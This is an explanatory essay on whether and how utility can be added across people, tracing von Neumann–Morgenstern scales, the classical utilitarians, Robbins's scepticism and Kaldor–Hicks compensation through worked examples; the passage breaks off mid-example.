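# Adding up utility across people

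## One person's utility, and why two people's cannot simply be added

Utilitarianism is the family of ethical views that rank one outcome above another when it contains more total well-being, counting everyone affected. Well-being here means how well a person's life or situation goes for that person. Leibniz was perhaps the first to formulate the doctrine, and Jeremy Bentham made it widely known. For a long time, however, adding up well-being across people had no clear foundation. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all argued for utilitarianism while taking the sum for granted.

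Economists and decision theorists have a method for assigning numbers, called utilities, to outcomes. A utility represents an outcome's place in one person's ranking. The ranking may reflect what the person prefers or how well off the person is, and these can differ. The method works on one person at a time, so it yields a scale for Ann and a scale for Bob but no information about how the two scales relate.

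### From a ranking to a scale

Suppose Ann prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. Any three numbers in descending order can represent this ranking, such as 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 2 and 1. These numbers are ordinal, meaning that they give a ranking and nothing else. They require only that Ann can compare any two drinks and that her comparisons are transitive (if tea is at least as good as coffee, and coffee at least as good as water, then tea is at least as good as water). But the size of the gap between 100 and 2 carries no information, so adding it to anything is pointless.

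In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to build a numerical scale of utility from a person's preferences among prospects. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability, like a lottery ticket or a medical treatment that might fail. The person's best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. For each outcome in between, the person names the probability *p* at which they would be indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a prospect that gives the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. That probability is the outcome's utility.

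Gustafsson and Kowalczyk do this with fruit. Someone likes bananas most, strawberries less and coconuts least. If this person likes a strawberry exactly as much as a coin flip between a banana and a coconut, strawberries score 0.5, halfway between the other two. If the person would swap the strawberry for a slim chance of a banana and otherwise a coconut, strawberries must lie close to coconuts. In an example from Bonanno's (2015) game theory textbook, a person ranks five outcomes, with one at the top, two tied in the middle and two tied at the bottom. One further question is enough to fix the scale. The person is asked what chance of the top outcome, with a bottom outcome otherwise, would be as good as a middle one, and answers 0.4. The five utilities are then 1, 0.4, 0.4, 0 and 0.

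Unlike the tea-and-coffee numbers, these numbers average correctly over risk. Suppose strawberries have utility *s* and apples utility *a*, and someone offers an even chance of one or the other. The person is indifferent between a strawberry and a gamble that gives a banana with chance *s* and a coconut otherwise, so we can replace the strawberry with that gamble, and do the same for the apple using *a*. The overall chance of a banana is then 0.5*s* + 0.5*a*, which is therefore the utility of the original gamble. This probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities is called the gamble's expected utility, and a person with such a scale always prefers the prospect in which it is higher.

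These numbers can be used to predict choices. In Bonanno's example, Susan prefers a 25% chance of a middling outcome to a 20% chance of a better one, and in both cases she otherwise gets the same third outcome. If the third outcome has utility 0, the better one 1, and the middling one *u*, her choice means that 0.25*u* is more than 0.20, so *u* is more than 0.8. She must therefore also prefer the middling outcome for certain to an 80% chance of the better one and a 20% chance of the third.

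All this holds only for people whose preferences over prospects meet certain conditions. They must be able to compare any two prospects, and their preferences must be transitive. Their preferences must also satisfy continuity, which guarantees that the indifference probability exists, and independence, which allows one thing to be swapped for its equivalent inside a larger gamble. Real people do not always meet these conditions. In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais put two choices to people well trained in probability. Most of them preferred an 89% chance of $5 million to a 90% chance of $1 million. Most also preferred $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $5 million, a 10% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No utility scale fits both answers. If $5 million has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0, the first answer puts the utility of $1 million below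 89/90 and the second puts it above 89/90. Bonanno takes the case as a reason to read the theory more as an account of how rational people should choose than as a description of how people do choose.

### The arbitrary unit

Setting the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0 was a convenience. If a scale *U* represents a person's preferences, multiplying every number on it by a positive *a* and adding any constant *b* gives a new scale, *aU* + *b*, that represents exactly the same preferences.

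Multiplying a person's utilities by a positive number and adding a constant *b* does not change the order of their preferences. If the person prefers one prospect to another, its expected utility is higher on the old scale. Multiplying both expected utilities by a positive number leaves the higher one higher. Adding *b* to the utility of every outcome adds *b* to both expected utilities, since the probabilities in each prospect sum to one, so the order still does not change. Converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit likewise multiplies it by 1.8 and adds 32 without changing how warm it is.

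Conversely, any two scales that represent the same person's preferences over prospects differ only by a multiplication and an addition of this kind. In one of Bonanno's exercises, Jane's five outcomes score −10, 26, 44, 98 and 170 on one scale and 5, 23, 32, 59 and 95 on another. Halving each number in the first set and adding 10 gives the second. Rescaling either set to run from 0 to 1 gives 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.

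Every such change leaves the ratios between Jane's steps the same. Her step from the second outcome to the third is a third as large as her step from the third to the fourth on both scales (18 against 54 on one, 9 against 27 on the other). Numbers of this kind are cardinal, so the sizes of the differences between them matter as well as their order. But one outcome can be "twice as good" as another on one scale and not on the other, because that depends on where the zero is. Nebel makes the parallel point about well-being in *Utils and Shmutils*, that many scales can represent the same facts and "no one scale is special".

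Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility represents a person's preferences. Bonanno calls a utility function "a tool that we use to represent her ranking, nothing more than that". In his example of a television game, two contestants can end up with $50,000 each, or one can end up with $100,000 and the other with nothing. A fair-minded contestant may prefer the even split to taking everything. Her utility is then higher for the split, but it does not follow that she herself is better off with half the money. Whether differences in von Neumann–Morgenstern utility also measure differences in well-being is a separate question.

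### Ann and Bob

A town council has an empty lot and can afford to build either a community garden (X) or a skate park (Y) on it, but not a swimming pool. Ann likes the garden best and the skate park least, so on her scale X is 1 and Y is 0. Bob likes the pool best and the garden least. He is indifferent between the skate park for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the pool and a 40% chance of the garden, so on his scale X is 0 and Y is 0.6.

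| | Garden (X) | Skate park (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Total** | **1** | **0.6** |
| Bob, with his scale multiplied by 3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| **Total with Bob's new scale** | **1** | **1.8** |

If we add the numbers, the garden beats the skate park, 1 to 0.6. If we then multiply Bob's scale by 3, his utility becomes 3 for the pool and 1.8 for the skate park, and stays at 0 for the garden. He is still indifferent between the skate park and the 60% gamble, since 60% of 3 is 1.8, and he would make every other choice exactly as before. But the total now favours the skate park, 1.8 to 1, even though we changed only the unit of Bob's utility and nobody's preferences.

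The garden wins if the multiplier is below 5/3, and the skate park wins if it is above. Neither Ann's preferences nor Bob's determine what the multiplier should be. Both scales originally ran from 0 to 1, but those numbers only labeled each person's own worst and best outcomes. We have no evidence yet that the pool would do as much for Bob as the garden would for Ann.

Adding a constant to one person's numbers, by contrast, does not change which option has the higher total. If we add 100 to all of Bob's numbers, the totals become 101 and 100.6, and the garden is still ahead by 0.4. Multiplying both people's scales by 3 also leaves the ranking unchanged. The missing information is therefore an exchange rate between Ann's unit and Bob's.

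### Comparing levels and comparing units

Interpersonal comparisons of well-being take two forms that are easy to confuse. We compare levels to find who is better off, for example whether Ann with the garden is better off than Bob with the pool. We compare units to find who gains or loses more, and by what ratio, for example whether moving from the garden to the skate park does Bob three times as much good as it does Ann harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes the two by identifying which changes one could make to everyone's numbers without losing any real information.

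If we may multiply each person's scale by a different number, then only comparisons within a single life make sense, as in the example of the garden and the skate park. If we must multiply everyone's scale by the same number but may still add a different constant for each person, then we can compare units across people. This is enough to rank options by total utility, at least when the same people exist whichever option we choose, so we don't need to compare levels. For example, adding 10 to all of Bob's numbers may make him look better off than Ann instead of worse off, but it raises every total by 10 and so leaves their order unchanged.

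Comparing people's levels of utility is not enough to add them up. Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, considers a scale that applies to everybody but is only ordinal, so it ranks people as better or worse off without measuring by how much. Suppose one outcome gives Ann 16 and Bob 0, and another gives Ann 9 and Bob 4. The first has the larger total, 16 against 13. Replacing every number by its square root keeps all the levels in the same order. But the first outcome becomes 4 and 0 and the second becomes 3 and 2, so the second now has the larger total, 5 against 4.

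How hard it is to compare well-being between people depends on what well-being is. If it is pleasure, comparisons are harder to justify, because each of us feels only our own. If it is the satisfaction of desires, we could treat everyone's most preferred outcomes as equal, and likewise their least preferred. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, it is not obvious that this is fair, since it would put a person content with cheap food level with a person whom only caviar satisfies. Comparison is easier if well-being consists of resources, or of what people are able to do and be, but those who think well-being is a matter of how life feels will object that this compares the wrong thing.

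### Whether to add at all

Suppose we somehow solve the problem of units and learn that 3 is the right multiplier for Bob, so that the skate park benefits him by 1.8 units and harms Ann by 1. A utilitarian will say the council should build it. Ann could accept every figure and still object that she bears the loss while Bob gets the gain, and that no one enjoys the total. Giving up 1 now for 1.8 later is sensible within a single life because the same person bears the loss and gets the gain, and some philosophers hold that the separateness of persons rules out reasoning the same way across lives. The utilitarian will answer that if the council builds the garden instead, Bob loses out, and by more than Ann would have lost with the skate park.

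Whether we can compare one person's units of utility with another's is a separate question from whether, if we can, we should add up gains and losses that fall on different people. Someone can consistently think that we can compare Ann's gains with Bob's but that adding them is the wrong way to rank outcomes. It is also consistent to add them while thinking that every exchange rate between people's units rests partly on a value judgement.

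A social ranking orders options from better to worse, taking into account everyone affected. Two modest principles can partly determine this ranking without adding up utilities. Under the Pareto principle, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, one option is better than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Anonymity, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call impartiality, requires that the ranking not depend on which person has which level of well-being.

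The Pareto principle and anonymity together can rank outcomes that neither can rank alone. Suppose one outcome gives Ann 10 and Bob 3, and another gives Ann 2 and Bob 9. Ann prefers the first and Bob the second, so the Pareto principle does not rank them. But by anonymity, the second outcome is exactly as good as one that gives Ann 9 and Bob 2, and both of them are better off in the first outcome than in that one. The first outcome is therefore better, and we only had to compare utility levels to show it.

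The Pareto principle and anonymity together cannot rank even some simple pairs of outcomes. In one outcome, Ann has utility 10 and Bob has 1. In another, Ann has 6 and Bob has 4. Even if we swap the names in one outcome, one person does better in the first and the other does better in the second. Adding utilities favours the first outcome, 11 to 10, while a rule that ranks outcomes by the worst-off person's utility favours the second, 4 to 1. Both rules respect the Pareto principle in this case, and both respect anonymity, so we need some other reason to choose between them.

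### Why the question will not go away

The Pareto principle cannot settle cases where a choice helps some people and harms others, and nearly all cases are like this. A new road shortens some people's journeys and puts traffic outside other people's bedrooms. A tax pays for schools that the taxpayer's children may never attend. Even a reform that benefits almost everyone usually leaves somebody worse off, and then the principle cannot rank it against the status quo. Combining everyone's rankings through a voting rule doesn't solve the problem either. Kenneth Arrow's theorem shows that, with three or more options and no comparisons between people, no rule can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions.

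Pivato (2009) observes in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that models which rule out all comparisons between people have to treat every Pareto-efficient outcome as equally desirable. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no available alternative is better for someone and worse for no one. If a cake is divided among ten people who each want as much of it as they can get, ten equal slices are efficient. Giving the whole cake to one of them is also efficient, since any other division would leave that person with less. A model with no comparisons therefore has to treat the two divisions as equally good.

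## The classical view: add everyone's pleasure

A classical utilitarian can easily explain why it is better to divide a cake equally among ten people than to give it all to one. On this view, well-being is pleasure and the absence of pain, pleasure comes in amounts, and a given amount is worth the same in anybody's life. If one person eats the whole cake, the other nine each miss the pleasure of a first slice, while the person eating gets much less pleasure from a tenth slice than from a first.

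Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and the economist Francis Edgeworth all held some version of this view between the 1780s and the 1880s. They measured outcomes by pleasure itself, not by numbers that represent a person's choices. If pleasure is a real quantity, there is a fact about whether Bob gains more than Ann loses, and we may multiply Bob's numbers by 3 only if he feels three times as much pleasure. The classical writers still needed a way to discover such facts and a reason to add the amounts.

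### Bentham's procedure

Chapter IV of Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) comes closest to a set of instructions. For one person, the value of a single pleasure or pain depends on its intensity, its duration, how certain it is and how soon it will come. To judge an act, Bentham adds fecundity, the chance that a pleasure will lead to further pleasures or a pain to further pains, and purity, the chance that a pleasure or pain will not lead to its opposite. When an act affects several people, he also counts its extent, the number of people it affects.

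The calculation begins with one of the people the act affects most directly. We add up the pleasures it seems likely to bring that person, immediately and later, and do the same for the pains. The balance between them is the act's good or bad tendency for that person. We then repeat this for everyone else affected, add up the good balances and the bad ones separately, and see which total is larger.

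Suppose the town council could do this for the skate park, with a third resident, Cara, and with made-up numbers:

| | Pleasures | Pains | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 4 (noise), 2 (lost sleep) | −6 |
| Bob | 7 (skating), 3 (new friends) | 1 (bruises) | +9 |
| Cara | 2 (watching) | 3 (noise) | −1 |

The good balances come to 9 and the bad ones to 7, so the skate park produces a net good of 2. We would get the same answer by adding all the pleasures (12) and subtracting all the pains (10), ignoring who feels what. Working person by person only helps make sure that we leave nobody out.

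Bentham never produced the numbers his method requires. He thought most of the quantities were measurable. We can give duration in minutes and certainty as a probability, and he discounted distant pleasures at the going rate of interest. But Warke (2000), in *A Reconstruction of Classical Utilitarianism*, quotes Bentham's admission of 1822 that intensity is "not susceptible of precise expression". In Chapter IV, Bentham warns against expecting anyone to go through the whole process before every moral judgement or law. He claims that we can keep the process in view, and that our reasoning becomes more exact the closer we come to following it.

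Other people's pleasures are even harder to measure, since a legislator has only indirect access to them. *Bentham on Mensuration* (2013) argues that Bentham knew this and was committed to calculating anyway, because he thought giving up calculation meant giving up rationality. He held that we know our own sensitivity to pleasure by introspection and judge other people's from their faces, gestures and conduct, and from what they tell us, which he trusted least.

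### Apples and pears

Bentham also doubted whether the addition made sense. In a manuscript sheet headed "Dimensions of Happiness", later printed by the historian Élie Halévy, he wrote that "one man's happiness will never be another man's happiness". He said you might as well "pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears", which would leave you with 20 of each, not 40 of one thing. The wording varies slightly between printed versions, but the meaning is the same.

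Bentham still assumed that different people's happiness can be added together. He wrote that this "addibility" may look fictitious when considered rigorously, but that without it "all political reasoning is at a stand". He thought it no more fictitious than the equal chances on which the mathematics of probability rests. No real die is perfectly fair, yet calculations that treat dice as fair work well enough. Likewise, he thought, speaking of total happiness is a convenient shorthand that leads to no false conclusions.

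Binmore (2011), in *Jeremy Bentham*, takes the remark about apples and pears to be about units: we cannot tell which of two rooms is warmer unless we know whether their thermometers use the same degrees. But Bentham's words better fit the worry that a gain to Bob is no gain to Ann, even if their pleasures are measured in the same units. That was Ann's complaint about the skate park.

Politics needs some way of setting gains to some people against losses to others, but this does not answer Ann's objection, because a rule that ranks outcomes by the worst-off person provides one without adding people's utilities together. And Ann and Bentham disagree about precisely whether the shorthand leads to false conclusions.

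Mill did not get much further. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he argued that each person's happiness is a good to that person, and that the general happiness is therefore a good to the aggregate of all persons. Binmore finds no other argument in Mill for adding one person's happiness to another's. An aggregate of people feels no pleasure of its own, so it is unclear how anything could be good to it.

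### "Everybody to count for one"

Mill credited Bentham with the maxim "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". Guidi reports in *Everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one* that the only similar wording in Bentham's works is in a book on judicial evidence that the young Mill edited. But Bentham certainly held the idea. In an essay from the time of the French Revolution, he imagined an impartial, benevolent being looking over a group of people. This being would be as glad to add to one person's happiness as to another's, and would value happiness in proportion to its size.

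So the maxim gives equal weight to equal amounts of happiness. If a dentist has time to spare either Ann a pain of 10 or Bob a pain of 1, and treats Ann, the dentist still counts Ann and Bob equally. Bob's pain counts for less only because it is smaller.

The philosopher Herbert Spencer objected that the greatest-happiness principle presupposes another principle, that everybody has an equal right to happiness. Mill replied that there is only one principle, because to call happiness desirable is already to hold that equal amounts of it are equally desirable, "whether felt by the same or by different persons". But the claim about different persons needs an argument. Few people would deny that an hour of pleasure on Tuesday is worth as much to Ann as an equally pleasant hour on Wednesday. It is much more controversial to claim that Bob's hour can make up for the loss of Ann's.

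Warke reads the maxim differently, as a rule that everybody's scale should have the same size. In his example, two friends, Ben and Geri, are choosing between an exhibition of Robert Mapplethorpe's photographs and one of Ansel Adams's. They can expect certain quantities of visual pleasure and of pleasure in each other's company, and at the Mapplethorpe some pain at impiety. Ben gives these three intensities of 0.3, 1.2 and −0.5, and Geri gives them 0.2, 0.8 and 0. Each person's intensities add up to 1, which is how Warke makes each of them count for one. The Adams exhibition has the higher total, 15 to 14.

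The result depends on the scaling. Ben's dislike of impiety enters as a negative number, so his other weights have to be larger for his total to reach 1, and his pleasures end up counting 1.5 times as much as Geri's. If we drop the minus sign when adding up the weights, all of Ben's have to be halved, and the Mapplethorpe exhibition then wins by 10.6 to 10.5. The maxim doesn't settle which scaling is right. Both scalings also rule out the possibility that one person feels everything more strongly than another, which Mill's version allows.

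### Sidgwick's argument

Sidgwick gave a fuller argument for the impartial sum in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He began with a single life. A reasonable person cares equally about all parts of that life, since a pleasure doesn't matter less just because it comes later. The person's overall good consists of the goods of all those moments. Sidgwick then took the same step across lives. Universal good consists of the goods of all individuals, and from what he called the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than the equal good of another. He concluded that a rational being ought to aim at good in general, not just at one part of it.

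An egoist can refuse to take up the point of view of the universe, and Sidgwick conceded that no argument will move egoists who claim only that they ought to seek their own happiness. Even someone who does take up that point of view does not have to add up everyone's pleasure, since a rule of favoring the worst-off person is also impartial. Sidgwick's argument for adding relies on comparing the lives of different people to the moments of one life, and those who stress the separateness of persons reject that comparison.

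Sidgwick also noticed that the sum gives no guidance when two outcomes have the same total. For these cases he added a principle of equality, on the ground that it must be reasonable to treat people alike if there is no apparent reason to treat them differently. Equality only breaks ties, so an outcome with 5 units of pleasure for each of two people beats one with 9 and 1, but loses to one with 9 and 2. Guidi argues that this principle is unnecessary because, if people have the same capacity for pleasure, the division of resources that gives the most happiness already makes them equally happy. That may be true of money, which we can divide as finely as we like, but a council choosing between a garden and a skate park can't divide its options that way. Sidgwick also expected ties to be common, because our measurements of happiness are so rough.

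### Edgeworth's unit

Edgeworth tried to supply the missing unit. Psychologists such as Gustav Fechner had been studying the smallest differences in sensation that people can detect, and Edgeworth applied the idea to pleasure in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). His unit is the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice, and it counts the same whoever feels it. To measure an amount of pleasure, we multiply the number of these steps by how long the pleasure lasts and how many people feel it. If one person enjoys an hour-long concert at 8 steps above indifference, and three people enjoy another hour-long concert at 3 steps, the second concert produces more pleasure, by 9 to 8. Edgeworth wanted "every just perceivable increment of pleasure to count for one", instead of every person counting for one.

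He did not claim to have proved that these steps are equal. He called their equality, even within one person's life, "a first principle incapable of proof", and compared it to treating events as equally probable when we cannot tell them apart. Bentham had made much the same comparison.

Later economists derived the claim that everyone's steps count equally from conditions on how society ranks outcomes. In *Bentham or Bergson?* (1975), Yew-Kwang Ng proposed that a change is for the better if at least half the people affected notice an improvement and nobody notices a loss. Suppose Ann gains one full step and Bob loses slightly less than one. Ann notices and Bob doesn't, so by Ng's condition the change is for the better. The same is true if Bob gains the step and Ann has the slightly smaller loss. So one person's step can't count for less than the other's, and we should add up the steps.

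Rossella Argenziano and Itzhak Gilboa start from a different condition. If two outcomes differ only in what one person gets, society should prefer one to the other exactly when that person can tell them apart and has the same preference. They also arrive at a sum, which gives more weight to people who can notice smaller differences.

Ng's condition is plausible for a single change, because a loss nobody notices seems to do no harm. But if Ann gains a step a hundred times and Bob loses nine tenths of a step each time, Bob ends up 90 steps worse off, even though each change counted as an improvement. Anyone who thinks Bob's losses might matter more than Ann's gains has reason to reject the condition from the start. The unit is also open to doubt. A wine taster may be able to tell forty grades of wine apart where most people can tell four, but that doesn't mean the taster gets ten times as much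 pleasure from wine.

### Diminishing returns

In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), Edgeworth asked how to distribute goods and labour "so that there may be the greatest possible happiness". Bentham had already argued that each extra bit of wealth adds less happiness than the one before, so the more equally people share a given amount of wealth, the greater their total happiness.

Suppose that anyone with *x* units of money has utility √*x*, where utility is an amount of well-being, and that we have 100 units to divide between two people. If each gets 50, each has utility 7.07 and the total is 14.1. If one gets 80 and the other 20, the total is 13.4, and if one gets everything, it is 10. Starting from the even split, moving 10 units from one person to the other lowers the first person's utility by 0.75 and raises the second's by 0.67.

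Binmore gives the general reason. If two people have the same utility function *u* and we divide one unit of money between them, their total utility is *u*(*x*) + *u*(1 − *x*). This is largest when *u*′(*x*) = *u*′(1 − *x*), meaning a little more money would do both people the same amount of good. Otherwise we could raise the total by moving some money to the person who would gain more from it. If extra money always does less good the more a person has, this condition holds only when the shares are equal.

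In this argument equality is only a means to a larger total, and Bentham thought other effects on that total limited how far a government should redistribute. People who lose property suffer disappointment as well as the loss itself, others begin to fear for what they own, and people work less if they expect somebody to take what they earn. He therefore ranked security of property above equality. He also thought losing a quarter of one's fortune would usually take away more happiness than doubling it would add. With square-root utility, by contrast, losing 25 of 100 units lowers utility by 1.3, while gaining 100 raises it by 4.1. If Bentham was right about losses, the best distribution depends on what people already have, not just on the amount available to divide.

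### Unequal capacity for pleasure

The even split is best because both people get the same pleasure from the same money. Suppose instead that Ann gets twice as much pleasure from any sum as Bob, so that her utility is 2√*x* and his is still √*x*. If Ann has *x* and Bob has *y*, an extra unit of money is worth about 1/√*x* to her and 1/(2√*y*) to him. These are equal when *x* is four times *y*, so Ann should get 80 and Bob 20.

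| Ann's money | Bob's money | Ann's utility | Bob's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 21.2 |
| 80 | 20 | 17.9 | 4.5 | 22.4 |
| 20 | 80 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 17.9 |

Someone who wanted Ann and Bob to be equally well off would instead give Bob the 80. The utilitarian division quickly becomes more lopsided as the difference in capacity grows. If Ann gets three times as much from money as Bob, she should have 90 of the 100 units, and if she gets ten times as much, she should have 99. In the extreme case, she is the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", who gains so much from everything that the rest of us should hand over almost all we have. The division looks especially harsh if Bob gets less out of money because he is chronically ill. His illness already makes him worse off than Ann at every level of income, and a utilitarian would give him less money because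 of it.

Edgeworth accepted the inequality and thought that real people differed in their capacities for pleasure and work. He held that those more capable of pleasure should have more goods and more pleasure, and that those more capable of work should do more of it, even if it tired them more. He attributed the differences largely to heredity and concluded that people below a certain level of capacity should have no children. The only protection he found for the worst-off was that their suffering near starvation would outweigh the pleasures of the most favoured.

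Bentham had replied in advance that we cannot tell how much happiness different people are capable of, and that treating them as equal is closer to the truth than any other general assumption. A simple example supports him. Suppose one of our two people has the utility 2√*x* and the other has √*x*, and each is equally likely to be the one with 2√*x*. An even split gives a total of 21.2 either way. An 80–20 split gives 22.4 if we guess correctly and 17.9 if we don't, which averages 20.1. In 1944 the economist Abba Lerner used reasoning of this kind to argue for equal incomes. The argument works only if we know nothing about who has the greater capacity. If we became 75% sure that it was Ann, the best division would give her about 66.

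In *Wealth and Welfare* (1912), the economist Arthur Pigou granted that inequalities would be justified if they matched people's capacities for happiness, but he denied that existing ones did, because wealth and poverty depend so much on historical accident. He also held that capacities depend heavily on education and upbringing, which a society can improve. This is a good reply to Edgeworth's claims about heredity, but it does not show that a utilitarian would spend most on the poor, because the people whose capacities would grow most with help may not be the poorest.

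A utilitarian can also defend the unequal division itself. Most of us would give a single dose of painkiller to whichever of two patients it will help more, and the utilitarian treats money the same way. But the patient the drug helps more is usually the one in more pain, whereas Ann is better off than Bob even before we give her the larger share.

Both the even split and the 80–20 split depend on a judgement about how much Ann feels compared with Bob. We can't infer this comparison from their choices under risk, which are the same whatever the multiplier on Ann's scale. Bentham assumed the multiplier was 1 because he couldn't measure it. Edgeworth hoped a future science of "hedonimetry" would measure it directly.

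## The sceptical view: different people's utilities cannot be compared

Ten years before Edgeworth proposed his unit of pleasure, the English economist William Stanley Jevons denied that any such unit could apply to more than one mind. Jevons accepted Bentham's utilitarian theory of morals and based his economics on a "calculus of pleasure and pain". But he wrote in *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871) that "every mind is thus inscrutable to every other mind". He argued that one person might feel everything a thousand times as strongly as another, and that if the ratio were the same for every pleasure and pain, we could never discover the difference. The town council faces the same problem with Bob, whose choices would not change if we multiplied his scale by a thousand.

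Jevons thought economics could manage without comparing different people's utilities. A shopper weighs a loaf of bread against the other things the same money would buy, and the baker weighs the money against the loaf. Each compares only their own feelings, which is enough to explain the price of bread but not to decide whether a government should tax the rich to help the poor.

### Robbins's argument

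Utilitarians answered the tax question by arguing that, because of diminishing returns, a pound does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. The economist Lionel Robbins thought that the great majority of his English colleagues took this for granted, and he attacked it in his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). He accepted that the more of a good a person has, the less they value an additional unit. But this is a claim about one person's scale. It does not follow that a rich person's last pound is worth less than a poor person's, because that compares positions on two people's scales.

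Robbins contrasted two disagreements. Suppose you and I disagree about which of two goods a man prefers at certain prices. We can ask him, or offer him both and watch what he does. Now suppose we disagree about whether he gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than his neighbour gets from £2,000. Asking them would not settle it, since each might claim to have more. A blood test would not measure satisfaction, and neither man can observe the other's mind. Robbins concluded that no evidence could settle the question, and that anyone who ranks one man's satisfaction above another's is making a value judgement. He called such comparisons "essentially normative" and said they have no place in pure science.

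Robbins knew that we compare different people's utilities every day, but he thought these comparisons were conventions, since they differ across times and places. People in Western democracies assume that those in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. Suppose a visitor insists that members of his own caste get ten times as much satisfaction from an income as members of a lower caste do. We could call this view hateful and warn that it leads to civil strife, but Robbins held that we could not show it to be false.

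Robbins was on the side of equality, and firmly believed that modern societies built on any other assumption were unstable. But he wanted people to defend the assumption as convenient or morally right, and he wrote that he was indignant at being told, as if it were a finding, that he was exactly as capable of satisfaction as his neighbour. He added that even if we could prove that a tax increases total satisfaction, we would still need a moral premise to conclude that the government ought to impose it.

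That last point is right, and a utilitarian can accept it. It is harder to accept that a comparison must be a value judgement because nobody can test it. Nobody will ever find out whether Julius Caesar had a headache on his tenth birthday, but it would be odd to call either answer a value judgement. If satisfaction comes in amounts, there may be a fact about who has more, even if nobody can discover it. Mongin (2018) makes a related complaint about Robbins's wider attempt to separate economics from ethics. Robbins appealed to the neutrality of science and the gap between "is" and "ought", but Mongin finds both essentially unrelated to such a strong conclusion.

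We also seem to have some evidence for comparing people's utilities. Robbins was willing to learn a man's preferences by asking him, which means trusting that his words reflect something in his mind. Someone who trusts a patient's screams can surely infer that the patient is suffering more than someone with a paper cut. Robbins could reply that choices reveal preferences but not amounts of satisfaction. But our confidence about the paper cut does not seem to depend on anyone's choices.

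The sceptic has a stronger case about precision. To choose between the garden and the skate park, the council must know whether Bob's multiplier is above or below 5/3, and comparing screams with paper cuts does not help with that. Robbins himself later played down the dispute, describing the practical implications of his differences with the economist Roy Harrod as "very slender" in a 1938 comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*.

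### Judging without comparisons

If Robbins was right, economists who wanted to give advice needed a standard that did not compare one person's utility with another's. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, Hicks (1939) likened their position to taking a temperature with an immense number of thermometers, all working on different principles. An economist could ignore them and use his own thermometer, but this would only replace people's preferences with his. He could average the readings, but an average needs weights, and Hicks saw no reason to choose one set over another. Even equal weights, as in Bentham's rule that everybody counts for one, were to Hicks "just one possible system".

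A change that benefits some people and harms nobody raises the total whatever positive weights we give to different people's utilities. Suppose Ann has apples and would give up to two for a loaf of bread, while Bob has bread and would accept as little as one apple for a loaf. If they trade at one and a half apples per loaf, both are better off, and we don't need to know who gains more. When no such improvement remains, the outcome is Pareto-efficient, or what Hicks called an optimum.

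The Pareto principle gives economists a way to criticise waste. A tariff or a monopoly may prevent trades that would help both sides, and economists can point this out without comparing anyone's happiness. But Hicks acknowledged that there are indefinitely many optima, which differ in how they distribute wealth. Someone who relies only on the Pareto principle cannot object to any of them, just as they could not object to one person getting the whole cake.

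### Compensation that nobody pays

Most reforms hurt somebody. In 1846 Britain repealed the Corn Laws, which had kept the price of grain high. People who bought bread gained and landowners lost. As the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* recounts, Harrod argued in 1938 that we can say the gains exceeded the losses only if we treat everyone affected as equal in some sense, an assumption Robbins thought science could not justify. The economist Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that we don't need that assumption, because it is enough that the gainers could have compensated the landowners in full and still come out ahead.

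Hicks proposed the same standard that year, and economists call it the Kaldor–Hicks test. The test does not require the gainers to pay anything. According to Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, Kaldor thought that whether the landowners should actually get the money was a political question.

Suppose Ann would pay up to £300 for a new road, and Bob, whose bedroom it would run past, would accept it for no less than £200. If the council builds the road and Ann pays Bob £250, both are better off, so the Pareto principle is enough to recommend the plan. If Ann pays nothing, the road still passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, but Bob has lost something worth £200 to him. Anyone who calls this an improvement is judging that Ann's gain outweighs Bob's loss, which is a comparison between two people made in money instead of pleasure.

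Money is a poor substitute for comparing utilities, because the rich can offer more of it. If Ann is a millionaire and Bob struggles to pay the rent, she may offer £300 to save a few minutes' driving, while he would accept £200 in return for years of bad sleep. Glick and Lozada object that all economic definitions of an efficiency improvement favour wealthy people or firms, in some cases because the results depend on who owned what beforehand.

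In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky found that the test can also give contradictory results. Feldman describes Scitovsky's case, in which a reform produces more of one good and less of another. For example, suppose Ann will always swap two loaves for one apple, or the reverse, and Bob will always swap two apples for one loaf. A reform changes the harvest from 20 apples and 10 loaves to 10 apples and 20 loaves.

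| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reform | 5 apples | 15 apples, 10 loaves |
| After the reform | 10 apples, 15 loaves | 5 loaves |
| New harvest, divided differently | 6 apples | 4 apples, 20 loaves |
| Old harvest, divided differently | 20 apples, 4 loaves | 6 loaves |

The reform helps Ann and hurts Bob, but she could compensate him by dividing the new harvest as in the third row. She would then have 6 apples instead of her original 5. Bob would have 11 fewer apples than before the reform but 10 more loaves, each worth two apples to him. The reform therefore passes the test.

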